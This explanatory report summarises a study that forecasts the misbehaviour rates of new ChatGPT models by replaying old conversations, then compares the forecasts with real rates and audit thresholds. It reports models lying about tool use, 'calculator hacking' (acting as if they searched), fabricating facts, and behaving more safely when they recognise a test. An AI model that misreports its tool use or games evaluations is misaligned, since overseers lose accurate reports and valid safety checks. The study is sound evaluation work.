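Williams and colleagues tried to remove this gap by testing new models on old conversations. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. A GPT-5 grader then checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehavior, 11 involving disallowed or unsafe content and 9 involving misalignment, such as lying about tool use. After release, the same grader checked a sample of the new model's real responses, so the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome.

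The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to those uses.

The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. The range column shows how far chance alone could move each forecast, at 95% confidence, if the forecast is based on 200,000 independent simulated responses, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study.

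| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Range from sampling error | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 11–22 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 179–219 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 19–33 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1–3.6 | 4.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 6–16 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 112–144 | 322.3 |
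| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 0.3–4.4 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which no one could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it was right 84% of the time about whether a rate would rise or fall, counting only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that Challenging Prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

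It was less successful at forecasting the size of GPT-5.4's rates. On the study's main measure, its forecasts were slightly worse on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's, though they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The researchers improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and froze these forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the results. However, the forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

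### Forecast error and sampling error

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the forecast came from 200,000 responses, it was based on about three cases. The actual rate would have produced about 70, so chance can't explain the difference.

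Three cases in 200,000 simulated responses give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000. A gate based on that forecast, with a limit of 10 per 100,000, would have passed the model easily, even though its rate after release was three and a half times the limit. The bound would still have been correct for the simulated responses.

Sampling error also doesn't explain some smaller misses. It could change the forecast for fabricated facts by about 12%, but the actual rate was two and a half times the forecast. In 12 of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4 misbehaved more often than forecast. A developer could allow for this by requiring each forecast to be well under the limit, but a threefold margin would have been too small in three categories, and even a 20-fold margin would have been too small for calculator hacking.

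To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations. This kept what users asked the same, so only the differences between the simulation and the real product remained. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected it. Tools are also difficult to simulate, because a search or a file may return something different the second time.

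Users' requests also change over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A forecast that is right on average could therefore be wrong for a particular week.

Outside testers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the study also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average WildChat forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat might be less useful for other companies' models, because its conversations also came from users of OpenAI's models.

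### How rare a new problem could the audit detect?

Forecasts for 20 known categories can't reveal a new kind of misbehavior, so Williams and colleagues also ran an automated audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The audit found no new kinds. They calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit to be very likely to find it.

They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed a 5% chance of missing one or more kinds. The Bonferroni correction gives each kind a tenth of that, or 0.5%. If a kind appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, the probability of nine or fewer appearances is very nearly

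e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

This equals 0.5% when λ is about 20. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000 = 0.00286%, or one conversation in 35,000. If a single appearance were enough for detection, λ would only need to be 5.3 and the threshold would be 0.00076%.

The calculation holds only if the audit detects every case of any kind of behavior that appears ten times or more. If it detected only half of the cases and still needed to detect ten, the threshold would double to 0.0057%. If it couldn't recognize a certain kind of behavior at all, no sample would be large enough. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is limited to one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, which was new with GPT-5.1. Researchers found it when they audited a simulated deployment of that model after the fact.

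The 700,000 conversations also took place after release. A pre-release simulation of 200,000 responses would have a threshold of 0.01% under the same assumptions. Even a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave more safely when it recognizes a test, which would make its harm rate lower in testing than in use. The calculation is the same as for plain and fictional requests. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 0.1% on prompts it classifies as tests and 2% on all others. If it correctly classifies 99% of test prompts, its measured rate is 0.12%. If it misclassifies 5% of users' prompts as tests, its rate in use is 1.9%. The model would meet a 1% limit in testing but exceed it in use.

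Those harm rates are invented, but the study measured how recognizable tests are to GPT-5.2. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as a test or real use. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work. A third looked for explicit statements in the model's reasoning that it was being tested for alignment.

| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests |
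|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can identify tests when asked, but it doesn't show that the model thinks about them while working. The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The last row includes only cases where the model wrote that it was being tested, so it may understate how often the model recognized a test. The monitors classified this kind of reasoning as affecting decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, but the study doesn't estimate how much the reasoning changed the rate of harmful responses.

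Simulated deployments were much harder to tell from real use, with all three rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. These results are for GPT-5.2 continuing its own earlier conversations. The clues might differ when a new model continues another model's conversations, and Williams and colleagues warn that even small mismatches between a test and the real product can reveal that it is a test.
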